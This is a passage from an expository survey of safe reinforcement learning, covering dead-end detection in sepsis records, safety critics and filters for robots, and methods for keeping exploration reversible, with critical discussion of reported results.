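Fatemi and colleagues first tried the idea on Life-Gate, a small grid world with "life gates" and "death gates". The agent knows only its position. In ordinary cells, a drift pushes it to the right with probability 40%, whatever it does. In dead-end cells, it has no control. At each step it moves right with probability 70% and otherwise stays put, until it reaches a death gate. The researchers stopped Q-learning before it had fully converged. Thresholds of −0.7 for $Q_D$ and 0.7 for $Q_R$ still separated most of the dead ends from the other cells, though learning errors put a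 few on the wrong side. A threshold of −0.2 for $Q_D$ could serve as an earlier warning.

The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, and covered 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Each record contained 44 measurements in four-hour blocks. The 25 possible treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A recurrent network compressed each patient's history into 64 numbers, which served as the state. Because deaths were rare, each training batch of 64 transitions included two that ended in death.

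A red flag required $Q_D \le -0.25$ and $Q_R \le 0.75$. Fatemi and colleagues flagged a treatment when its own values met these thresholds, and a patient's state when the median values over all 25 treatments met them. The table gives the share of test patients with a red flag at various times before the end of their record.

| Hours before the end | State flagged, patients who died | State flagged, survivors | Treatment flagged, patients who died | Treatment flagged, survivors |
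|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

False alarms were rare, but the flags missed most deaths. Even four hours before the end, 78% of the 282 test patients who died had no red flag on their state. Roughly 62 of them did, as did roughly 8 of the 2,660 survivors. Using the D-network alone would have flagged 26.4% of the patients who died and 0.5% of the survivors.

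The reported false-alarm rates are probably too low, because Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds from histograms of the same test patients they used to evaluate the flags. They also did not test the method on data from a second hospital.

The test for a red flag is also much looser than the definition of a dead end. In a dead end, all 25 treatments have a value of −1. A state gets a red flag if 13 of them have an estimated death risk of 25% or more and the R-network also signals danger, even if the other 12 look safe. Fatemi and colleagues used the median estimate instead of the best one because the best of 25 is often an error about a treatment that doctors rarely gave. They warn readers not to treat red flags as exact mathematical dead ends.

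### Why the records can't show that a treatment did harm

Fatemi and colleagues report that 12% of treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. This figure matches the share of treatments flagged at 24 hours. But 10.6% of these patients were in a flagged state at that point, so many of the flagged treatments may have gone to patients who were already very ill.

Fatemi and colleagues offer further evidence from 151 test patients with long enough records before and after their first flag. The estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. Until then, the patients who died and those who survived had similar values and similar scores for organ failure. The networks also rated other treatments as safer than those the doctors chose. The researchers conclude that treatment may have played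 a role in the decline.

The opposite explanation fits the same data, because doctors give more vasopressors when a patient is getting worse. Imagine 100 patients whose records look identical. Doctors can see at the bedside that half are more seriously ill, but the records don't include this. Suppose the sicker patients have a 40% risk of death, the others have a 5% risk, and the drug has no effect. If doctors give a high dose to 40 of the sicker patients and 10 of the others, about 33% of the high-dose group will die, against 12% of the low-dose group. A network trained on these records would give the high dose a $Q_D$ of about −0.33 and flag it as dangerous. Training on more records of the same kind would make the network more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

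The security proof doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The study also defines "death" as the last entry for a patient who died, which can come hours or days before biological death and includes cases where the hospital disconnected life support. A state may therefore look hopeless partly because families and doctors decided to stop treatment there. Fatemi and colleagues list the causal link between treatments and outcomes as future work.

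### Estimating the worst outcomes

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023), which shares two authors with the earlier work, presents a more cautious method called DistDeD. It estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the expected return, and scores each treatment by its conditional value at risk, the average return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. DistDeD also adds a penalty from conservative Q-learning that keeps the networks from overrating actions that are missing from the data.

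They retrained the old and new methods on 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database, with hourly measurements. DistDeD raised warnings about ten hours earlier on average than the old method. But a more pessimistic score crosses a given threshold sooner for every patient, and DistDeD also flagged survivors earlier by a similar margin.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) gives a fairer comparison because it uses every possible threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance at telling patients who died from survivors, and 1 is perfect. The old method scored 0.66 and DistDeD scored 0.79. Adding only the penalty to the old method raised its score to 0.77, about four fifths of the improvement. Learning the distribution without the penalty also gave 0.77.

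The small extra gain from combining them makes sense, because the returns here take only two values. If the probability of death is $p$, the return is −1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = -\min\{1,\ p/\alpha\}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a 4% risk scores −0.4 and any risk of 10% or more scores −1. An exact distribution would thus rank patients in the same order as $p$, except that all patients with a risk of 10% or more would tie. The improvement presumably comes from networks that learn $p$ more accurately. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments, so confounded records remain a problem.

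### Letting a robot explore up to the boundary

When a robot can test its own actions in simulation, the boundary around the dead ends can be used more directly, to override unsafe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let a task policy maximize reward until it selects an action that would cross the boundary. A recovery policy, trained only to avoid failure, then acts in its place.

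Zhang and colleagues modify an earlier method called Recovery RL, which estimates how likely the current task policy is to fail. They instead estimate how likely the recovery policy is to fail. An untrained task policy fails from almost anywhere, so Recovery RL blocks far too many actions and the robot never gets the practice it needs. They compare this to a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. With an expert ready to take over, as the recovery policy does, the beginner could keep practising.

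Their score is a positive cost with discounting. Suppose nothing is random and every dead end leads to failure within $H$ steps. An action that enters a dead end then has a cost of at least $\gamma^H$ under the best recovery policy, while a safe action has a cost of 0, so a threshold of $\gamma^H$ separates them perfectly. The car takes longest to crash from the dead end $(2,3)$, where it crashes in two steps, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the threshold is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. When outcomes are random, even safe driving has a small positive cost and the proof no longer applies.

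Zhang and colleagues tested five navigation tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must reach a goal while avoiding hazard zones. Each episode ended at the first violation. The table covers three of the tasks. The baseline is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that here ignores safety.

| Robot | Method | Reward | Test episodes with a violation | Violations during training |
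|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | SAC | 12.6 | 75% | 12,375 |
| | Recovery RL | 1.2 | 7.8% | 408 |
| | Zhang and colleagues | 14.1 | 3.5% | 236 |
| Car | SAC | 16.7 | 73% | 14,850 |
| | Recovery RL | 1.8 | 4.3% | 1,006 |
| | Zhang and colleagues | 15.4 | 9.1% | 786 |
| Dog | SAC | 17.0 | 91% | 31,450 |
| | Recovery RL | 7.0 | 22% | 546 |
| | Zhang and colleagues | 7.0 | 4.8% | 706 |

With the new boundary, the point robot earned about twelve times as much reward as with Recovery RL, and the car robot about eight times as much. The dog-like robot, which is harder to control, gained no reward and had more violations during training. A risk-averse version of SAC produced a better final car policy than the new method, with a reward of 18.7 and violations in 3.5% of episodes, but it had 6,199 violations during training.

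The recovery policy also worked with task policies that had not been trained alongside it. When Zhang and colleagues attached it to an already trained SAC policy for the point robot, violations fell from 75% to none in 500 test episodes, and reward fell from 12.6 to 10.6. The recovery policy took over on about 28% of steps.

### What the data have to contain

All these methods need examples of both failure and survival. If a log contains only careful drives, the −1 never appears, and a table of Q-values that starts at 0 stays there, even for $(0,2)$. If instead every driver who reached $(2,2)$ held speed and crashed, the Q-value for braking there keeps its starting value because nobody tried it. The learner then labels $(2,2)$ a dead end if the table starts at −1, but not if it starts at 0. Starting at −1 has its own problem, since even a parked car would be permanently labelled a dead end,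 for the same reason that the upper bound in the previous section got stuck at 1.

In an environment without randomness, a single survival proves that a state isn't a dead end, but proving that it is one requires seeing every course of action from it fail. The sepsis study's training set contained 1,509 patients who died, which would give about 60 final transitions for each of the 25 treatments if doctors had used them equally often. The networks had to generalise to combinations of state and treatment that weren't in the data. Fatemi and colleagues note that deep networks tend to overestimate values, which makes dead ends look survivable and leads to missed warnings. The large effect of the conservative penalty in Killian and colleagues' test suggests that overestimation was a real problem.

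An underestimate of the danger also weakens the security cap. If the network gives a true dead end a value of −0.7 instead of −1, an action that certainly leads there gets a cap of 0.3 when it should get 0. Only the dead ends need accurate values, however, and an agent can learn these without first learning the rest of the environment, because dead ends lead only to other dead ends or to failure. Fatemi and colleagues show that the cap remains valid if the dead-end values have reached −1 and the other estimates are never positive and never too optimistic compared with the states that follow. Neural networks don't guarantee these conditions.

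Zhang and colleagues addressed coverage by deliberately collecting failures. Half of their two million pretraining transitions came from an SAC agent's training and half from random actions, because the SAC agent's failures were too similar. They kept only the last 100 steps before each violation. Their danger estimate uses only actions found in these data, but the recovery policy may try an unfamiliar action when every known action looks unsafe. A variant restricted to known actions was unsafe.

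The danger estimate and the recovery policy stay fixed once the robot starts its task, so if the pretraining data missed a dead end, only the task policy can learn to avoid it. The violation counts in the table start after pretraining, so they exclude every failure in that data.

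## How do safety critics score danger in continuous control?

A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so no table can list a danger score for every state. A neural network has to estimate the score instead. Researchers have mostly trained it to predict one of three quantities: whether a failure is imminent, how much cost the agent will incur, or how small the safety margin will become.

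An example drive shows how these differ. The car starts at $(5,2)$, accelerates to $(2,3)$, brakes to $(0,2)$ and crashes. It could still have stopped from $(5,2)$, but not from $(2,3)$ or $(0,2)$.

### A classifier of imminent failure

Intrinsic fear, the method of Lipton and colleagues, uses a classifier. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the agent stores the last $k$ states in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. A network $F$ learns to tell the two apart from batches with equal numbers of each. Its score for the next state then lowers the target for Q-learning (discounting omitted):

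$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With $k=1$, the drive puts only $(0,2)$ in the danger buffer, which gives the late warning described in the first section. With $k=2$, the buffer also contains $(2,3)$, so the agent is penalized for the actual mistake, accelerating at $(5,2)$. With $k=3$, the buffer also contains $(5,2)$, even though that state is safe. The right $k$ differs from state to state, and nobody knows it in advance. When Lipton and colleagues tried a small $k$ on balancing a pole on a cart, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the network's warning came only five moves before the fall, too late to prevent it. They settled on $k=20$.

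The labels record only what the agent did, so a careless driver's crashes make $(5,2)$ look dangerous for every driver. The equal batches also inflate the scores. Even if only 1% of all states belong in the danger buffer, a state of average danger gets a score of 0.5.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty lowers the average reward per step by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger states. For their Atari games, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is a negligible 0.005. For a toy game in which a player earns more near the top of a hill but can fall off, they used $\lambda = 40$, and the same $\varepsilon$ would allow a loss of 0.4. Every agent with intrinsic fear still learned to stop falling within 14 runs of that game, while the ordinary deep Q-network kept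 falling periodically. In the Atari game Seaquest, however, intrinsic fear raised the reward without reducing the rate of catastrophes.

### A critic of expected cost

A cost critic estimates the discounted sum of future costs,

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots\big].$$

If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, then without discounting this is the probability that policy $\pi$ crashes. Like the estimate in Recovery RL, it usually describes the agent's current policy instead of the safest one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the state $(5,2)$ scores 0.81 under a policy that always accelerates there and 0 under one that brakes. The current policy's cost is the right quantity for a constrained MDP, but to find irrecoverable states, the critic has to score the safest policy.

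A cost that appears only at the crash also doesn't measure near misses. With the best driver, a car at $(0,1)$ and a car parked five cells from the wall both score 0, although a slight delay in braking would wreck the first. And an average can't distinguish rare, large costs from frequent, small ones. A 1% chance of a cost of 100 scores the same as a certain cost of 1.

As with dead-end values, discounting lowers the scores of distant failures, so a crash that is certain to happen in $n$ steps scores $\gamma^{n-1}$. The agent can compensate with a lower alarm threshold, but then it will also react to small risks of an imminent crash.

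### A critic of the worst margin

The exact reachability equation, $V(s) = \min\{h(s), \max_a V(s')\}$, scores a state by the smallest margin $h$ along the best path from it, with negative numbers for failures. This score reflects near misses and doesn't depend on the current policy. But a learner can't find it just by repeatedly applying the equation to its own estimates, because the equation, like the one for $V_{\min}$, can have many solutions. For a car parked five cells from the wall with its engine off, $V = \min\{5, V\}$ holds for every number up to 5, so an estimate that starts at −3 stays there.

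Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this by adding a discount:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\big\{h(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big\}.$$

For the parked car, the only solution is now 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, one update moves the estimate from −3 to −2.2, and each further update removes a tenth of the remaining error. In general, if two sets of estimates differ by at most $e$ in every state, they differ by at most $\gamma e$ after an update, because taking a minimum or maximum can't widen the gap. This makes the update a contraction, so repeating it leads to the same solution from any starting point. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* notes that the undiscounted update is not a contraction.

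Discounting changes the answer, though. Let the margin be $d$ and score every crash −1. From $(0,2)$ every action crashes, so

$$V(0,2) = (1-\gamma)\cdot 0 + \gamma\cdot(-1) = -\gamma.$$

The best action at $(2,3)$ is to brake, which leads to $(0,2)$, so

$$V(2,3) = 2(1-\gamma) + \gamma\min\{2, -\gamma\} = 2(1-\gamma) - \gamma^2.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is −0.61, and the critic correctly labels the state unsafe. With $\gamma = 0.6$ it is +0.44, and the critic labels the state safe even though it is irrecoverable. The sign changes at $\gamma \approx 0.73$.

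The table gives the scores for each state of the drive. The cost critic uses $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Signal | $(5,2)$, safe | $(2,3)$, irrecoverable | $(0,2)$, irrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear label, $k=1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fear label, $k=3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost, careless driver | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Expected cost, best driver | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Worst margin, $\gamma=0.9$ | 4.1 | −0.61 | −0.90 |
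| Worst margin, $\gamma=0.6$ | 4.4 | 0.44 | −0.60 |

In an exact solution of the discounted equation, any error caused by the discount makes a state look safer than it is. This is because $\gamma$ can be read as the probability that the drive continues after each step, and a drive that stops early may end before its worst moment.

When outcomes are random, the version of the equation in *A Unified Bellman Operator* can hide danger because it averages $V$ over the possible next states. Suppose an action leaves the car safely parked four cells from the wall 90% of the time and otherwise crashes it, for a value of $-1$. The average is $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 3.5$, which looks like a comfortable margin despite the one-in-ten chance of a crash. An engineer also has to design the graded margin the critic needs, which is easy for distance to a wall but harder for a robot's balance.

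Recent papers disagree about how to handle the discount. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Fisac and colleagues' discounting ad hoc but accepts that their approach scales to higher dimensions. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted update that keeps the boundary $V=0$ in the right place and reports close agreement with exact solutions in numerical experiments.

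Researchers usually raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training to make the critic more accurate. *$\lambda$-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this also weakens the contraction that keeps training stable, and that information about a fall travels back only one step per update, through estimates that are often wrong early in training. Their method takes the worst margin recorded over a random number of steps $n$, which averages about 100 before they cap it. It includes the critic's own estimate for the last state only with probability $\delta^n$. Any $\delta$ below 1 makes the update a contraction, so accuracy and stability no longer depend on the same setting.

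On simulated and real Unitree G1 humanoid robots, Chen and colleagues' method located the boundary and estimated the margin more accurately than one-step updates whose discount rose from 0.9 to 0.99. But their critic finds states that one fixed walking policy can't survive, and a better policy might survive some of them.

### A penalty that survives discounting

Thomas and colleagues use a single value function for reward and safety, and make the crash penalty large enough that discounting can't hide it. The first section gave their lower bound on the penalty $C$, which assumes that failure follows within $H^*$ steps of entering an irrecoverable state. An unsafe action then earns at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and $-C$ at every step after that, while a safe action can earn at least $r_{\min}$ for ever. The safe action has the higher value if

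$$\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma},$$

which rearranges to that bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, it simplifies to $C > 1/\gamma^{H^*} - 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 when $H^*=10$ and about 1.73 when $H^*=100$. The same reasoning would repair the worst-margin critic. If a crash scored −10 instead of −1, the value of $(2,3)$ at $\gamma=0.6$ would be $0.8 - 3.6 = -2.8$, which has the right sign.

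The SMBPO algorithm learns about crashes mostly from simulated drives. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict the next state. SMBPO starts from states the agent has really visited, uses these predictions to simulate ten steps under the current policy, and applies the penalty to any simulated crash. The simulations are short because each prediction feeds into the next, so errors accumulate. About 90% of the data in each training batch comes from these simulations.

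Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots (a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid), with five runs each. Its reward was similar to or higher than that of four model-free safe methods, with a fraction of their violations. The same algorithm without the penalty learned about as fast but had more violations. Larger fixed penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning.

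However, the competing methods used cost critics with very short horizons. Thomas and colleagues followed an earlier tuning procedure and tried only discounts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, then selected 0.5 or 0.6 with alarm thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4. Under the formula $\gamma^{n-1}$, these settings flag an inevitable failure only two to four steps ahead, depending on the robot. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a cost critic with a longer horizon would have done.

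The safety proof for SMBPO covers a more cautious algorithm than the one tested. That algorithm uses a model that returns a set of possible next states, and it plans for the worst of them. The proof assumes the set always includes the true next state. In the experiments, planning for the worst was too conservative and harmed exploration, so SMBPO averages over its ensemble of models instead.

An appendix proposes an extension of the proof to random outcomes. It defines an action as irrecoverable if even the best policy afterwards fails with probability at least $p$. But if $p$ is 5%, for example, no fixed penalty can separate every action with a risk just under 5% from every action with a risk just over 5% when the riskier action earns more. When rewards are non-negative, no value of $C$ satisfies the appendix's condition.

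### Telling the policy how far away failure is

Heavy penalties can also make an agent too cautious to learn its task. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, show this in a grid world where the agent must cross an island without entering the water. After some early failures, a deep Q-network gave low values to every cell and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to the network's input, it learned to reach the goal.

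Most environments don't report how far a state is from a violation, so Mani and colleagues train a network to predict it. For each state, the network estimates a probability distribution over the number of steps until the next violation, up to a fixed horizon. The policy receives this distribution as an extra input and learns how to use it, but nothing blocks its actions.

The table shows the effect on constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard safe learning algorithm, averaged over five runs.

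| Task | Performance, CPO | With safety input | Violations, CPO | With safety input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | return 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 drops | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic | 9% success | 47% | total cost 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | return 6.3 | 11.6 | 1.61 per 100 steps | 1.49 |
| Pressing buttons in order | return 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.64 per 100 steps | 1.53 |

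Performance improved much more than safety. Violations fell by about a quarter in the first two tasks and by only about 7% in the others, and the hand still dropped the pen almost 4,800 times during training. The results also varied widely between runs. In the driving task, the standard deviation of the success rate was 34 percentage points.

Giving CPO the current policy's expected probability of failure instead did not help. Mani and colleagues attribute this to CPO's cost critic, which already provides the same information. Their network learns from a wider range of past behaviour but, like intrinsic fear, measures only how soon failures have followed a state. They acknowledge that a state from which failure is unavoidable but still far off would look safe.

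### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm by Eisele and colleagues, treats unfamiliar states as failures. It trains seven networks to predict the next state and marks regions as off limits where their predictions differ too much. It then trains a safety filter entirely inside this learned model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the agent stays both safe and within the familiar region. Otherwise, it receives a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the simulated run ends.

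The filter's value $Q$ therefore reflects how long the agent can expect to last. If $T$ is the number of steps before it fails or leaves the familiar region, then

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \ge \log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{1-(1-\gamma)Q}{2}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of 0 means at least 69 steps on average. A small extra penalty discourages the filter from ruling out more actions than necessary. The agent then collects real data with the filter active, and the networks retrain on these data. The familiar region grows, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

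Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR with ten runs on each of two tasks. In the first, a cart had to carry its pole to a goal near the end of the track. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run and earned more reward than the other safe methods. In the second, a two-legged walker had to move forward without falling or jumping too high. Dyna-SAuR matched the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, a common method that penalizes expected safety violations. A model-based method with no safety mechanism earned more reward than all the safe methods on both tasks.

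Eisele and colleagues report that Dyna-SAuR reduces failures a hundredfold, but they exclude failures that occurred while collecting the initial data. They collected these data without safety constraints, using a stabilising controller and replacing every second action with a random one. The cart needed 30,000 steps and the walker needed 4 million, which equals the number of steps in 100 rounds of Dyna-SAuR's later training on the real environment. The competing safe methods had equally long warm-ups before their failures were counted, so the comparison is reasonable. But anyone using Dyna-SAuR on a physical walking robot would still need to obtain those 4 million steps.

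They also checked the learned model on two slices of the cart's state space. In the familiar region, every prediction they tested was within 0.01 of the true next state. Predictions were also accurate in some of the area outside it, so the filter was more conservative than necessary.

### Learned filters on a real hand

Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, tested a learned filter on a physical robot hand with 16 joints. The hand had to move objects such as a knife and a wineglass into a series of target positions without dropping them. The filter trains in simulation on top of a finished task policy and adds a correction $\delta$ to each of its actions. At each step until the object falls, it earns

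$$r = \frac{1}{1 + w\lVert\delta\rVert^2/16}.$$

Small corrections leave this reward close to 1, so the filter's critic estimates something like discounted survival time. An operator can lower $w$ while the robot runs to let the filter intervene more.

When motion-capture cameras tracked the object, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4, with 1,200 goals attempted in each condition. It also lowered the share of goals reached from 95.2% to 91.5%. Losing 44 goals to prevent 12 drops may be worthwhile for a wineglass but not for a rubber duck. With only a depth camera on the wrist, the filter cut drops from 88 to 46 and lowered the share of goals reached from 71.8% to 66.7%. Of the 46 remaining drops, 40 involved the wineglass.

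In simulation with the rubber duck, Chuang and colleagues also compared their filter with worst-margin critics trained on Fisac and colleagues' discounted equation. One version of the critic-based filter switches to a fallback policy when the critic predicts a violation. The other picks the action closest to the task policy's choice among those that score at least 95% as high as the fallback action.

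| Filter | Goals reached | Goals ending in a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Learned correction | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Worst-margin critic, closest acceptable action | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Worst-margin critic, switch to fallback | 79.3% | 8.2% |

The learned correction did best, but this doesn't show that survival time is a better signal than the worst margin, because the filters used different learning algorithms and Chuang and colleagues compared them on only one object. Results also varied by chance between training runs. In another test with the duck, the learned correction achieved an average of only 80.4% of goals over three training runs, and they deployed the best of three.

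### Errors near the boundary

A critic's errors do the most harm in states whose true value is close to zero. If its estimates can be wrong by up to $e$, it may misjudge any state whose true value lies between $-e$ and $e$. Agents often enter this band in pursuit of reward, as when the car earns more by driving faster or the cart's goal is near the end of the track. Engineers can require an estimated value above $e$ instead of 0, but this also keeps the agent out of some safe states.

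As with dead-end values, the errors tend to make states look too safe, here because the critic takes the maximum over actions. Suppose all ten actions in an irrecoverable state have a true value of −0.5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. The highest of the ten estimates will average about +0.12, so the state will usually pass as safe. To counter this, Thomas et al. and Eisele et al. train two critics and use the lower estimate. Chuang et al. used the conditional value at risk for their worst-margin filters, as DistDeD does for dead ends.

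Failures become scarcer as the agent improves, leaving less data about the boundary. Eisele and colleagues point out that networks trained on squared error are most accurate where they have the most data. They therefore start 30% of the cart's simulated runs, and 45% of the walker's, from states that preceded a failure. For the cart, they choose states 10 to 50 steps before the failure, when the filter can probably still prevent it. When they removed both these starting points and those taken from high-reward runs, performance fell and failures rose. Chen and colleagues produce failures by pushing the robot off balance at the start of each episode.

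Both approaches need a simulator or a learned model in which failures do no damage. Ganai and colleagues warn that learned reachability values need many samples and that networks can forget what they have learned, which makes safety hard to guarantee when the agent has a limited number of attempts. Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer prevents some of this forgetting because it never discards a failure. But it also keeps labels from old policies, including labels for states where the agent would now brake in time.

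## How can an agent tell that it cannot go back?

The critics in the previous section can be trained only if someone specifies which states are failures. Without such a list, an agent can still check whether it has a way back. A rover at the bottom of a crater may not have broken any rules, but if it can't climb out, it can't explore anywhere else. A state is returnable if some policy leads from it back to a chosen home state.

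### Exploring only with a way home

Many exploration algorithms send the agent wherever it has been least often. Their guarantees assume that the environment is ergodic, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually undo every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems violate this assumption, because they would break before the agent had explored much.

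They therefore consider only policies that preserve a way home. Let $\beta$ be the agent's belief, a probability distribution over possible transition rules $P$. Suppose an operator recalls the agent at a random time $T$. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\big[\Pr(\pi_r \text{ reaches home from } S_T)\big] \ge \delta,$$

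where $S_T$ is the state that $\pi_o$ has reached at the recall. The same return policy has to serve for all the rules the agent considers possible. If the way home is either the upper path or the lower one, and the agent can't find out which before choosing, it has only an even chance of getting back, although a way home certainly exists.

Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a cautious approximation. After every move, their algorithm computes a lower bound on the probability of getting home from each state. It then picks the most informative exploration policy that keeps this bound, averaged over the states where the agent might be recalled, above $\delta$.

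The bound can't rely on averaged transition rules alone. Suppose the way home leads over a ledge that the agent thinks it has an 80% chance of being able to climb. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability 80%, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home. In reality, a ledge that is too high stays too high, so the chance of getting home is 80% however often the agent tries. The algorithm corrects for this by subtracting $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$ for each attempt. An agent in the averaged model needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the algorithm subtracts 0.4 in total and the bound is 60%. The risk of getting stuck is then overstated by a factor of two, at 40% instead of 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor from their grid world.

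In a test of the method, a simulated rover explored 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. The table shows how much each version of the method reduced the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy.

| Required chance of getting home | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
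| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious version learned more than twice as much. A version that used the averaged rules without the correction did as badly as the unrestricted one, even when it required a 98% chance of being able to return.

Moldovan and Abbeel also argue that safety is a property of policies, not of states. If a step has a 1% chance of trapping the rover, taking it once may be acceptable, but a rover that takes it 500 times has less than a 1% chance of getting home. A list of permitted states and actions can't distinguish these two cases.

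### Growing a set of returnable states

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, solve a simpler problem. The agent knows where each move leads, and nothing is random, but it doesn't know which states are safe. It can measure a safety feature, such as the steepness of the ground, that has to stay on the right side of a threshold. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from at least one state known to be safe and repeats three steps:

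1. Predict the feature in unvisited states with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between measurements and gives error bars. Keep the states that meet the threshold even on a pessimistic estimate.
2. Of these, add to the safe set those that the agent can reach from it in one move and from which it can return through states that passed step 1.
3. Go to the most uncertain state in the safe set that might help to enlarge it, and take a measurement there.

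If the feature varies smoothly enough, with high probability the agent never violates the threshold and eventually finds the whole region it can safely explore, up to a chosen accuracy.

In a test on a 120-by-70-metre patch of Mars, with a hill the rover couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave, SafeMDP explored over 80% of this region without an unsafe move. When Turchetta and colleagues imposed only the slope limit, the rover soon reached a place from which it had no safe path onward. With only the return requirement, it drove over the edge of the crater, because its map of possible moves treated Mars as flat and every place as returnable. SafeMDP needs no list of unsafe states, but it needs a threshold and an accurate map of possible moves. The rover test used narrower error bars than the proof requires.

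### Learning to undo

Neither method scales easily to robots with continuous states and unknown dynamics. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy earns reward for returning the robot to its starting conditions. If that reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, the reset policy's Q-value is its probability of success.

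Before each forward action, the algorithm checks this value. If $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the robot doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over early. If the reset policy then fails $N$ times in a row, the algorithm treats the state as irreversible and calls for a hard reset, in which a person puts everything back.

In a simulated task of pushing a puck, with $N=1$, the method needed 64% fewer hard resets than standard training. Raising $N$ to 4 cut them by a further factor of 2.5 and lowered the reward by less than 25%. A simulated cheetah running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with standard training and earned more reward. But standard training resets the robot after every episode, whether or not it is stuck, so part of the reduction comes from skipping routine resets. The effect of the threshold $Q_{\min}$ is better evidence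 that the Q-values identify irreversible steps. In a small grid world, raising it from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening training.

A failed reset doesn't prove that a state is irreversible, because the reset policy may just lack the skill. Its Q-values can also be wrong in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues used 20 networks to estimate them. With a single network, the puck-pushing robot never learned its task and still needed many hard resets. The agent also has to get stuck before it can learn what to avoid, and the method treats all hard resets as equally bad, though Eysenbach and colleagues note that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

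### Asking a person for help

A robot that tries to reset itself several times before calling for help wastes time whenever it is stuck. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, train a classifier to recognise irreversible states directly. In their method, PAINT, a state is reversible if it belongs to the same connected part of the environment as the starting states. The robot asks for help when the classifier's estimated probability that the current state is reversible falls below 0.5.

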